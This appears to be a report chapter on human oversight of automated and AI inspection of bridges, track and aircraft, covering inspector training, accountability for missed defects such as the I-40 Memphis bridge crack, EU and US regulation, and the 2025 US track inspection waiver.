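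### A practice plan for inspectors

The draft below adapts the reactor rules to inspectors. The numbers are starting points, and an owner should adjust them once it has its own test results.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Unaided field inspections | At least seven shifts a quarter, reporting before seeing any AI results |
| Blind tests | Every six months, with 60 known defects among a larger number of sound parts; find at least 42 and stay within a false-alarm limit |
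| Requalification | After too few shifts or a failed test, 40 hours with a qualified inspector and a new test with different defects |
| Apprenticeships | Search first and see the AI's findings afterwards; qualify by passing the same blind test |

**Unaided field inspections** should involve searching a whole section of track or structure, not just visiting places on the AI's list. Casner and colleagues make a similar distinction for pilots, who probably don't keep their instrument-scanning skills sharp by moving the controls as a display directs. An inspector who walks to a location the AI has marked practises verification but not searching, because the AI has already done the search.

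Seven shifts a quarter would take up about 13 per cent of an inspector's time, assuming 220 shifts a year. For 20 inspectors, that is 560 shifts, or two and a half full-time jobs. Besides giving inspectors practice, the shifts let the owner compare their reports with the AI's and see what each has missed. US track inspectors who still examine the track every week would easily meet the minimum, as long as they search before looking at the machine's measurements.

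Field shifts alone are not enough, because an inspector could spend all seven on track without defects and learn nothing about what they would miss. **Blind tests** provide that feedback by using known defects whose locations the inspector does not know. The owner can start with the specimens from its baseline trial. To avoid rewarding inspectors for remembering a few familiar faults, the defects should change between tests and include some that require judgment, such as a screw that looks sound but is in a place where screws have broken before.

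Campbell and colleagues discussed a pass mark of 70 per cent for bridge inspectors, which on a test with 60 defects means finding 42. An inspector who detects 81 per cent of defects on average would fail such a test about 1 per cent of the time, while one who detects 60 per cent would pass about 7 per cent of the time. An inspector close to 70 per cent could easily pass one test and fail the next, so a narrow failure calls for a second test before any lasting decision.

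The interval between tests depends on how fast skill fades. If inspectors lost 10 per cent of it each quarter, someone who began at 81 per cent would be down to 74 per cent after six months and 70 per cent after nine, and an annual test would come too late. To find the real rate, the owner should compare average scores after different amounts of practice, because one person's score on 60 defects can easily be five percentage points too high or too low by chance.

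Requalification is meant to restore an inspector's skill, so the supervised hours should focus on what the inspector missed. Someone who overlooked cracks at welds needs different practice from someone who saw the marks and dismissed them. Until the inspector passes, a qualified colleague should examine the same places independently.

Apprenticeships can include AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with it and did not get significantly worse afterwards. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better quality measures than those who trained conventionally. This retrospective study covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI can help beginners learn.

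Apprentices will probably learn more if they search a bridge span and write down their findings before seeing the AI's list, because they then get feedback on every difference. If they see the list first, they may learn to confirm its findings without learning where to look. An instructor should check each difference, because apprentices who treat the AI's list as the answer key will also learn its mistakes.

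The owner must also start training people before it runs short of inspectors. Suppose it needs 20 qualified inspectors, loses 10 per cent of them each year and takes four years to train a new one. Two apprentices have to qualify every year, so eight must be in training at any time. If the owner stopped recruiting and restarted only when it needed more inspectors, it would have to begin with 28 to still have 20 three years later.

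## Deciding who answers for a missed defect

Even skilled inspectors and attentive reviewers miss defects, so an owner needs to decide in advance who answers for each kind of miss. Otherwise blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the defect, while the people who chose the camera, the alert threshold and the staffing carry on as before.

### The I-40 bridge at Memphis

On 11 May 2021, a contractor inspecting the bridge that carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi at Memphis found a fracture in a steel girder and called 911. The authorities closed the bridge, which about 41,000 vehicles crossed each day. Repairs took nearly three months and cost about $10 million. The girder was a hollow box that tied the ends of an arch together, like the string of a bow. According to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication* (2021), the fracture had cut through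 the top plate, one side plate and nearly half of the bottom plate. UALR Public Radio reported that engineers would expect the whole span to collapse if such a girder failed.

A kayaker photographed the crack from the river in 2016, and the engineering firm Michael Baker International filmed it with a drone in May 2019. But the Arkansas Department of Transportation, or ARDOT (2021), said the firm was then inspecting the cables and upper part of the bridge, not the steel below. Four months later, an ARDOT inspector led the yearly close-up inspection of that steel and reported no problem. Michael Baker's inspectors found the fracture in 2021, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*.

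For 20 months, a video showing the damage existed alongside a clean report on the same girder. Nothing in ARDOT's account suggests that anyone was assigned to check the lower steel in the video or compare the video with the report. The case is evidence about responsibility for images rather than about AI, but an owner whose cameras take a million images will face the same problem on a much larger scale. For each survey, the owner should write down which parts someone must examine in the images, who that person is and when they must finish. It should treat everything else in the images as unexamined.

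Unexamined images are still worth keeping. Software could have searched the 2019 video for cracks in the lower steel at little cost, if someone had been required to deal with the results. Some owners may prefer to delete such images because the images could later prove that a defect was visible. Deleting them would reduce the owner's legal risk but deprive investigators of evidence like the pictures RAIB used at Audenshaw.

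### One dismissal and 18 recommendations

Six days after the closure, ARDOT announced that it had dismissed the employee who conducted the 2019 and 2020 inspections for failing to carry out his responsibilities. He had told a senior engineer that it was unsafe to move the access platform along the outside of the girder, where he could have examined the girder from within arm's reach. ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection* describes a memo in which the engineer rejected this concern, writing that inspectors normally worked that way, that the platform had safety features, and that the inspector had done it himself when a colleague was at the controls.

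Whoever was right about the platform, the inspection report should have listed the girder as not examined at close range. A manager would then have had to find another way to reach it or accept the risk openly. Reviewers likewise need a way to record that a photograph is too blurred or badly angled to judge. If their software offers only "defect" and "no defect", they will end up passing some places that nobody could judge.

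In its own report, published that November, ARDOT still put much of the blame on the dismissed inspector, who had been responsible for that part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020. It also criticised managers for not properly dealing with concerns colleagues had raised about his work. The department did not rotate its lead inspectors, and its inspection reports did not show who had inspected which part. A different inspector, who had never inspected that part of the bridge before, examined the girder in 2018 and also missed the crack.

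The crack was therefore probably visible during as many as five yearly inspections. If each inspection had only a 50 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others, all five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. A run of misses like this suggests a shared cause, such as the same person using the same method each year, and dismissing that person would leave the method in place.

The federal review that ARDOT requested made 18 recommendations on quality control, inspection procedures, resources, calculations of how much load a bridge can carry, and assessments of erosion around foundations. It also made 18 commendations, according to *National Roadshow Series*, a presentation by ARDOT's director (Tudor, 2022). The review faulted the department for lacking highly qualified engineers to oversee inspections (Local Memphis, 2021). ARDOT replaced the managers of the section responsible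 for large bridges, began rotating inspectors and put a licensed engineer on site for complex inspections. The programme's new head still told THV11, a local broadcaster, that the inspectors in the field were responsible for looking at such critical parts. He was right that inspectors had to look, but they cannot arrange their own rotation or act on complaints about themselves.

An earlier test made the crack harder to catch. In 1982, a contractor for Tennessee, which co-owns the bridge, tested the weld with ultrasound. The contractor recorded a minor flaw but missed two much larger cracks a few inches away. In 2011, the federal government advised states to test welds of this kind unless they had already done so. The Memphis bridge counted as tested, so the advice did not apply to it. ARDOT's spokesman later accepted that another test would have improved the chance of finding the flaws. A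 clean result from an AI system could mislead later staff in the same way. The record should give the exact area examined, the method and the date, so that nobody takes the result as proof that the metal nearby is sound.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares what can happen to people who work with automated systems to the way the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over it, protecting the system's reputation. On his blog Memex, the writer John Naughton gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

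The Memphis inspector fits the idea only partly. He had more control over his work than a safety driver has over a car's software, and the crack was large enough to photograph from the river. A reviewer of flagged images fits better, because other people choose the camera, the threshold, the queue size and the time for each image.

The earlier example of a million images, 100 of them with defects, shows how unfair it could be to blame individual reviewers. On average, the AI fails to flag five defects and reviewers dismiss another 9.5. If surveys were monthly and had the same results, reviewers who performed exactly as the owner expected would still dismiss 114 real defects a year. An owner who disciplined someone for each of these would be punishing a detection rate it had accepted in advance. Nobody could reasonably blame the reviewers for the 60 defects a year that the AI failed to flag,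 because they never saw them.

The usual reply is that a named signatory keeps standards high. A person who signs an inspection and risks their licence on it has a strong reason to do it properly, while shared responsibility can leave everyone assuming that someone else has looked. Raymond Tillman, a licensed engineer, made a version of this argument to UALR Public Radio about the Memphis bridge. He argued that an inspector could say they had seen nothing and the matter would end there, whereas an engineer would have known about the ultrasound results and the cracks in similar bridges, and would have looked harder.

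The Memphis case gives this reply some support, since ARDOT could not tell from its reports who had inspected which part. But keeping the same lead inspector year after year did not help anyone find the crack. A licence is also unlikely to make someone much better at seeing cracks, since inspectors' backgrounds explained little about their results at Purdue. Tillman's argument is stronger on what the engineer knows and can do about it. A signature is most useful when the signer knows enough to doubt a clean result and has enough authority to delay the train or aircraft until someone has checked.

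To test whether blaming the reviewer for a miss is fair, the owner can put the same image, unannounced, into the normal queues of several other reviewers. If six out of ten also dismiss it, replacing the first reviewer will achieve little, and the owner should look at the image quality, the instructions or the workload. If all ten catch the defect, the first reviewer may need training or rest. Accident investigators call this a substitution test. It works only if the other reviewers do not know that the image matters, because a crack is much easier to see when a reviewer knows there has been an accident.

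### Who signs today

Present rules mostly assume that the person who signs has examined the object or supervised people who did.

| Work | Who signs or leads | What the rules ask of that person |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft maintenance | An authorised mechanic, repair station or airline | A mechanic must have done the work before, or have shown that they can |
| European aircraft maintenance | Certifying staff, on behalf of the maintenance organisation | Six months of relevant experience in the previous two years |
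| US track inspection | A qualified person whom the track owner has designated | Experience or training in track inspection, and written authority to order remedies |
| US bridge inspection | A qualified team leader | Approved training and inspection experience, and presence at the bridge throughout |

In US aircraft maintenance, whoever signs for the work approves the aircraft's return to service only for that work. A mechanic who signs for a lightning-strike inspection, for example, does not vouch for the engines. A European certificate of release to service is similarly limited to confirming that the organisation has properly carried out the work ordered and knows of nothing that would endanger the flight. US airlines must also bar anyone who carried out a critical repair from doing its required inspection. By the same principle, a software supplier should not sign for its own system's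 results.

US track inspectors have the best match between responsibility and power. They sign a record of each inspection, and they can order a repair or a speed restriction. The new federal waiver also requires a qualified person to review the geometry measurements. Track owners must act on any defect they know of or "have notice" of. If a railroad stores a clear picture of a broken rail and nobody opens it, lawyers could argue about whether the railroad had notice. The owner would do better to set its own rules for images that nobody has examined.

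The bridge rule is the hardest to reconcile with remote review. It requires the team leader to be at the bridge during a routine or close-up inspection, so reviewing drone photographs at a desk can help prepare for or supplement that inspection but cannot replace it. Minnesota's engineers worked within this limit when they took the AI's findings back to the Robert Street Bridge.

### Signing for images that nobody saw

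A reviewer who sees only flagged images can honestly vouch for their judgments of those images, but not for the whole track. In the million-image example, the reviewer could accurately state, "I judged all 10,094 images that the software flagged on this run and confirmed 86 defects. No person examined the other 989,906 images." The statement should also give the software version, the alert threshold and the places without usable images.

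Someone else has to answer for the 989,906. The manager who approved the system is the best candidate, because that person can lower the threshold, add a camera or bring back a patrol. They would sign once for each software version and route, after seeing the coverage table and the test results. The approval should state the miss rate the manager accepts. If the AI then misses five defects in 100, as expected, the manager answers for having accepted that rate. If it misses 20, investigators should ask why nobody noticed the change.

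If signatures are divided like this, everyone might sign for a small part of the inspection and nobody for the result. One signatory should therefore confirm that each planned location has either a result or an open action, and that inspectors have visited the places the cameras missed. Before signing, this person should also check what share of seeded defects the reviewers have found recently, because a reviewer's list of dismissed alerts looks just as tidy after their score has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent.

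An aircraft technician's signature means something different under each way of reviewing photographs. Delta's technicians look at every photograph, so they can sign much as they would after a visual inspection, allowing for what a camera cannot show. If Donecle's software removed 500 of 1,000 photographs, the technician would be relying on the software for half of them.

### European aviation policy

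The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) set out its policy on this kind of reliance on AI in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. If people fully and independently verify an AI tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its task. EASA expects qualification when safety work depends on output that nobody has checked this way, and it wants stronger evidence where the risk is greater.

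Reviewing only flagged images is not full verification. An unflagged image is in effect a report of no defect, and nobody checks that report. In the million-image example, people verify about 1 per cent of the results. If the AI's marks are already on the photographs, automation bias may prevent even a technician who looks at every one from verifying independently. A maintenance company that wants to avoid qualifying its tool should have technicians record their own findings before they see the software's.

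EASA also sorts AI into levels by how people and the system share the work. The examples in the last column are illustrative and don't come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | A possible inspection example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting drone photographs by date for the archive |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Marking possible dents on photographs that a technician examines in full |
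| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Removing photographs it judges sound while a technician supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Completing an inspection and reporting the result |

After a change from the Level 1 example to the Level 2 one, people would no longer check the photographs that the software removed. The owner should therefore treat the change as a new system, even though it might look like a minor software setting that saves technicians some time.

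The detailed rules are still being developed. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, the agency released a third version of its AI concept paper for comment. This version extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA (2026) said a consolidation phase would follow.

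For now, an airline can use EASA's conference paper as a list of questions, including whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has two articles that would fit AI inspection well. They apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

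Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to follow the supplier's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before introducing such a system at work.

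Both articles help more with alerts than with misses, because a reviewer can override an alert but has nothing to override when the software misses a defect. Six months of logs may also not be enough. Staff at Audenshaw first photographed broken screws nearly four years before the train derailed, so an owner of track or bridges should keep its logs for several years.

The Act reaches fewer inspection systems than one might expect:

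| Inspection system | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Road bridges | Possibly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Gas, water, heating and electricity networks | Possibly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Railway track | Generally no, because railway safety law takes precedence |
| Aircraft | No, because aviation law takes precedence |

The first two rows come from the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of those supply networks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets this category as covering only software used by organisations that their national governments have formally identified as critical. Under the draft, detecting worn parts can be a safety function, but predictive maintenance software does not count if it is only one precaution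 among several and is not essential for safe operation.

A crack-detection system could therefore become high-risk once the owner withdraws the inspectors who examine the whole bridge. The European Commission says that anyone classifying a system should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. It doesn't discuss this case, so an owner would need legal advice. If a supplier sells the software as an aid to inspectors and the owner uses it to replace them, the owner may also have changed its purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the supplier's legal duties.

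Adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. A system may be exempt if the AI only improves on work that people have already completed. This could favour having people inspect first and the AI check afterwards, provided the inspectors actually finish their work. The draft appeared in May 2026, before the latest amendment to the Act, so the final version may differ.

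That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements, which had been due to start in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities, which own many bridges, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A highway authority that buys software in 2027 could use it for more than two years before the requirements apply. Instead of waiting, it can write the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 into the purchase contract.

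When lawmakers write new aviation rules on AI safety components, they must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, which is in a different part of the Act, so nothing yet guarantees that the aviation rules will require reviewers to have enough training, support and authority. Railway law has a similar arrangement.

### The new product liability rules

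The AI Act sets duties that apply before an accident, and Directive (EU) 2024/2853 governs some of the claims afterwards. The directive covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the previous rules.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases, such as when the manufacturer withholds that evidence. While the software is under its control, the manufacturer can also be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

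Software is defective if it does not give the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a missed crack does not automatically make it defective. Suppose a supplier states that its system finds 90 per cent of 50-millimetre cracks and must not replace close inspection. If the system misses one such crack but otherwise performs as stated, it may not be defective. An injured passenger would have a much stronger case if the supplier had advertised the system as a replacement for inspectors and knew that it could not detect cracks on wet steel. A reviewer's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owed that passenger, although the manufacturer might recover part of the money from the railway.

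Owners gain less from the directive than passengers do. Only individuals can claim under it, so a railway cannot use it to recover the cost of a wrecked train or a closed line. Recovering those losses depends on the railway's contract with the supplier, which should give the railway access to logs and test results and set out what the supplier pays if the system performs worse than promised. An owner can itself count as the manufacturer if it develops inspection software for its own use or substantially modifies a supplier's product.

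### Setting the time limits and dividing the duties

A reviewer who confirms a defect achieves nothing if the repair comes too late, so the owner also has to set time limits. Suppose a type of damage becomes visible W days before it becomes dangerous, and the cameras pass every I days. In the worst case, the damage appears just after one pass and waits until the next for its first photograph. The time left to process the image, review it, check the site and make the repair is then

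W − I

With 20 days' warning and a pass every ten days, this leaves ten days to act. Staff at Audenshaw had a month to deal with the clips, which would be far too long here. If the AI misses the damage on the first pass and finds it on the second, no time is left (W − 2I = 0). An owner that wants a second chance to find the damage has to run the cameras more often or restrict trains as soon as the alert appears. Passes every five days would leave ten days even after one miss.

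The draft table below divides those ten days into one for processing, three for review, two for the site check and four for the repair. Two reviewers spending just under four hours a day could judge the 10,094 flagged images in three days. The supplier's row includes the regulator because, before the crash of UPS Flight 2976, neither Boeing nor the regulator had received reports of all the earlier bearing failures.

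| Party | Answers for | Records | Authority | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The choice of cameras, coverage and alert threshold, the number of staff, and any decision to withdraw inspectors | Coverage table, test results, accepted miss rate, places not inspected | Stop using the AI and send inspectors back | Two days to check a confirmed alert on site, then four to repair the defect or restrict traffic |
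| Supplier | The performance it promised, the limits it knows about and the effects of its updates | Software versions, test data, misses that any customer has reported | Withdraw a faulty version | One day to process images; one day to warn every customer and the regulator of a dangerous gap |
| Reviewer | A careful judgment of each image in the queue | First answer, any later change, images too poor to judge | Order a site check or a temporary restriction without a manager's consent | Three days for each survey, with no quota per hour; immediate action on urgent defects |
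| Signatory | Confirming that every planned place has a result or an open action | Software version, number of images no person saw, reasons for any refusal to sign | Refuse to sign, hold an aircraft or order an inspection by hand | By the end of the review for track; before the next flight for aircraft |
| Regulator | The decision to allow fewer human inspections, and checks that its conditions still hold | Conditions of approval, reported misses and incidents from all owners | Examine records, require new tests, suspend the approval | A decision before inspections fall, then a review at least once a year |

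## Reducing human inspections in stages, and when to restore them

On 5 December 2025, the US rail regulator granted a waiver that cuts visual inspections of busy track from two a week to one, and restores the second if monthly geometry measurements reveal too many defects. The waiver relies on geometry measurement rather than AI vision, but the owner of any automated inspection system also has to decide how far to cut human inspections, what to monitor and when to restore them.

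### From the 2018 tests to the railroads' request

The track inspection rules date from 1971. Long Island Rail Road has had a waiver since the 1970s that lets it inspect track by eye once a week and with a geometry car every quarter. Freight railroads wanted something similar using unstaffed equipment on ordinary trains. In 2018 the regulator began approving test programmes, and six of the largest railroads eventually ran one. Each railroad was to measure track geometry more often and reduce visual inspections in phases, meeting safety targets before moving to the next phase.

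According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, the railroads asked for 12 to 18 months for each programme, but none kept to its timetable, and the programmes ran for 18 to 32 months. CSX took the longest and never tried to go below two visual inspections a week. The regulator later acknowledged that several railroads had never gone below the required frequency, so the tests produced much more evidence about frequent geometry measurement than about infrequent visual inspection.

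BNSF, a freight railroad with 32,500 miles of track, completed all five phases. In January 2021 it received a waiver for its test territory in the Powder River area and for its main line between Chicago and Los Angeles. That July it asked to add 4,717 miles of track, including its line to Seattle, but the regulator refused. A court later ordered the regulator to allow the expansion, as Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours automated inspection, quotes the court as calling the refusal "arbitrary and capricious".

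Meanwhile, a working group of the regulator's advisory committee, which included railroads and unions, met 11 times to try to agree on new rules. In October 2023 the regulator told the group that the tests had shown potential safety benefits from more geometry measurement, but that a fuller assessment needed wider use. The group decided it could not reach a consensus, and the task closed in March 2024 without a recommendation.

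The Association of American Railroads then asked for a national waiver in April 2025. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request.

| | Usual rule on busy track | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a week | Two a month | One a week |
| Geometry measurement | Generally optional | Monthly | Monthly |
| Action on a severe geometry defect | Immediate when an inspector finds it | Within 48 hours | As soon as a reviewer validates it |
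| Action on other geometry defects | Immediate when an inspector finds it | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours of validation |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | None | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Return to two visual inspections a week | Not applicable | After two months above the limit | The following week |

The regulator chose one inspection a week because that was the most common reduced frequency in the test programmes, and because it wanted wider experience at that level before considering a further cut. It will review the results after the first year, and the waiver expires after five years.

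### How the waiver works

A railroad gives 30 days' notice and lists the sections of route it wants to include. It cannot change the list for a year, which stops it from dropping a section that performs badly. It trains the affected inspectors and supervisors, then measures all main track and sidings in those sections at least monthly. The monthly requirement does not cover crossovers or diverging routes.

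Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the qualified person reviewing the measurements finds it is an error, such as a false jump in gauge where two rails cross. Staff then verify each defect at the track. The railroad must "protect" the defect, for example by slowing trains, within the time listed in the table.

Those deadlines start only when the reviewer validates the measurement, and the regulator requires prompt review but doesn't set a time limit in hours. In the previous section's draft timetable, four of the ten days pass before a reviewer finishes, so an owner copying the US conditions should set a deadline that starts when the train passes.

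A geometry defect here is a deviation large enough to require trains to slow to the limit for a lower class of track. A severe defect, which the regulator calls a "multiclass drop" defect, requires a drop of two classes or more. By the Saturday after each run, the railroad calculates the number of geometry defects and severe defects per 100 miles tested. If there are more than 2.0 defects or 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles, it must return to normal visual inspections from Sunday and continue them until both rates are back within the limits.

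**The size of the reporting group** greatly affects how the limits work. Each railroad proposes how to group its sections of route, and the limits apply to each group as a whole. Union Pacific put about 2,200 track miles into ten groups, an average of 220 miles each. BNSF put about 24,000 track miles into two territories, an average of 12,000 each. The table assumes that there is one run a month and that severe defects occur independently. It compares well-maintained track, which has half the permitted rate of severe defects, with poor track, which has twice the permitted rate.

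| Miles in the group | Severe defects permitted per run | Chance that well-maintained track exceeds the limit | Chance that poor track stays within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0 | 10% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9% | 41% |
| 12,000 | 12 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

In a 220-mile group, a single severe defect restores the second weekly inspection, and whether one occurs depends largely on chance. A 12,000-mile group gives a reliable average but can hide a bad section. If 200 of its miles had 10 ordinary defects per 100 miles and the rest had 1.0, the average would be 1.15, well within the limit of 2.0. An owner can address this by using large groups for the general limit and checking each section separately over several months.

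**The ban on manipulation** forbids a railroad from slowing its trains on a whole route just before a measurement run and lifting the restriction afterwards without repairing anything. Fewer deviations count as defects at the lower speed, so the regulator treats this as attempted data manipulation. It encourages railroads to slow trains before a run if they keep the restriction until they have repaired the track, and it can ask for the maintenance records.

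Under a ban of this kind, an owner can still choose not to look for defects. Murphy (2026) reports that a BNSF manager told a conference that the railroad was deliberately not training its image-recognition system to find one regulated defect, a piece of metal jammed between the rail and its supporting plate. Each one requires trains to slow to 25 miles per hour, and he said there were thousands. BNSF's spokeswoman called these his personal views and said the system would need considerable development to detect the defect reliably. But in 2024 the regulator had found that BNSF's human inspectors seemed reluctant to report conditions that required a speed restriction. An owner who loses money on every defect found has a reason to find fewer, whether people or machines do the inspecting. The regulator's power to run its own measurement vehicles over the same track and compare the results is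 therefore valuable.

**Public reporting** helps outsiders check the railroads' figures. Within five days of the end of each month, a railroad must report the miles it tested, its defect rates, the location of every defect, any inspections it missed, and all derailments, including the cause of any that were due to track. The regulator has promised to publish these reports with its own analysis. Railroads must also report any derailment on waiver track within 24 hours, however little damage it causes. The regulator can pause a railroad's waiver even if the railroad has met every condition, for instance if the regulator's inspectors get significantly different findings from the railroad's.

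Even opponents preferred these conditions to BNSF's earlier waiver. The Transportation Trades Department (2025), which represents rail unions, called them the minimum level of transparency for such programmes. It complained that little of BNSF's performance data was public and that the regulator had not provided the records one union requested.

### What the railroads' test results measure

The railroads say their tests made track safer. BNSF reported that geometry defects per 100 miles inspected fell by 63 per cent on its Chicago–Los Angeles line between 2020 and a three-month period of 2021. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that the defect rate fell nearly fivefold in Norfolk Southern's test. The track workers' union agreed that automated cars found more defects than visual inspection did.

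These falls are good evidence that measuring track geometry often, and repairing the problems found, improves it. They are weak evidence about the effect of cutting visual inspections, because the programmes made those cuts while also measuring more often. A railroad that measured more often and kept every visual inspection might have had the same fall, or a larger one. The railroads needed a waiver to do fewer visual inspections, but they did not need permission to measure more often, as SMART-TD (2025), a union of train crews and other rail workers, told the regulator.

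They reply that inspectors who spend less time on routine runs can do more useful work. Norfolk Southern said that during its 18-month test, conditions the automated system cannot detect also improved, because inspectors had more time for them. This claim matters more to the dispute than the fall in geometry defects, and a trial could test it directly.

The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* gives a more dramatic comparison. Over two years, manual inspections detected 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while technology combined with reduced inspections found 4.54 per 100 miles on the test section. The two rates come from different parts of the railroad. The article quotes BNSF's argument about geometry defects just before giving the figures, so they probably count only those. Nobody knew how many defects the track contained, so neither figure is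 a probability of detection (POD), and the higher one does not mean that the test track was in worse condition.

The ratio of 454 to 1 may also exaggerate the difference. If the figures are per 100 miles inspected, an inspector who covers the same 100 miles twice a week would report about one defect a year (104 × 0.01). Monthly geometry runs would report about 54 a year (12 × 4.54), though some may be the same defect reported on successive runs. The ratio would then be closer to 50 to 1.

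### Types of defect or cases of defects

The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), says that automated inspection can detect only 26 per cent of track defects. This figure is a percentage of defect types. The union's president, Cardwell (2025), explained to Congress in *Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell* that the regulator requires railroads to look for 23 types of defect and that six of them, or 26 per cent, concern geometry. When he spoke at the hearing, he gave slightly higher numbers, with 27 per cent of 27 types detectable.

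BMWED nevertheless words the claim on its website as a share of "all track related defects", and says that 74 per cent of the defects human inspectors identify are of kinds the systems are not designed to detect. The union's own tally of records from BNSF and Union Pacific gives quite different shares:

| Reported defects | BNSF | Union Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Found by human inspectors, all types | 7,142 | 645 |
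| Found by human inspectors, geometry only | 156 | 16 |
| Found by automated measurement | 719 | 35 |

Geometry defects made up only about 2 per cent of the defects that inspectors found, and at most 11 per cent of all reported defects once the automated results are added. These shares would support the union's argument better than its 26 per cent figure does. But none of these percentages measures safety, because they treat a loose bolt and a broken rail alike. The list of the 17 other defect types is more useful to an owner, because each is a row in the coverage table that geometry measurement leaves empty.

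The automated systems reported more than twice as many geometry defects as Union Pacific's inspectors and nearly five times as many as BNSF's. But BNSF's inspectors reported at least 42 severe geometry defects, while the automated systems reported only ten. The inspectors pass eight or nine times a month, so they may have reached some of these defects first. Finding severe defects sooner is one of the benefits a railroad gives up when it cancels half of the inspectors' visits.

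### What the defect limit can miss

The two limits count only geometry defects that the measuring system finds. They can reveal poor maintenance of the track's shape, but they provide little information about joints, fastenings, drainage and the other things people still inspect. A railroad could miss many more loose fastenings after the change and stay within both limits. Its rate of geometry defects might even fall, because it now measures and repairs geometry more often.

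Mike Rush, the association's senior vice president of safety and operations, answers that geometry shows whether the parts are working, because the rails will eventually move if ballast shifts or sleepers rot. This argument is sound when damage develops slowly enough to leave time to act between the first movement and a derailment. It did not hold at Audenshaw, where the rails were still within the repair limit nine days before they spread under a train. Geometry measurements also give little protection against an obstruction or a sudden washout.

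After an Amtrak train derailed at Joplin, Montana, in 2021, killing three passengers, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that automated inspection should supplement inspectors and not replace them. Larsen and Titus (2025), two members of Congress, cited the board's report when they opposed the railroads' request.

The effect of cancelling inspections on the remaining types is easy to estimate. Suppose inspections take place every *I* days and each has a chance *p* of finding a given defect, independently of the others. The average time between the defect appearing and an inspector finding it is

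*I* × (1/*p* − 1/2)

If *p* is 50 per cent, inspectors find a defect after about five days on average with two inspections a week, and after ten and a half days with one. With weekly inspections, the track would therefore contain twice as many undiscovered defects of this kind at any moment. To keep the average at five days with one inspection a week, the inspectors' POD would have to rise from 50 to 80 per cent. The railroads argue that better-focused inspectors make up for fewer visits, but an improvement that large would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. With two inspections a month, as the railroads had asked, even inspectors who never missed anything would take more than seven days on average to find a defect.

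### Why derailments give slow answers

The regulator calls preventing track-caused derailments the waiver's most important potential benefit. These derailments are also the outcome the public cares about, but too few occur to judge a change quickly.

Let *E* be the number of track-caused derailments an owner would expect during a trial at the old rate, and *r* the factor by which the change multiplies that rate. Suppose the owner knows the old rate exactly and uses a one-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false warning. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, it needs approximately

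*E* = [(1.645 + 0.842√*r*)/(*r* − 1)]<sup>2</sup>

For a 20 per cent rise, *r* is 1.2 and *E* is about 165 expected derailments. Routes that normally have 20 track-caused derailments a year would take more than eight years to reach that many, which is longer than the waiver lasts. For a 50 per cent rise, *E* is about 29, which would take about a year and a half.

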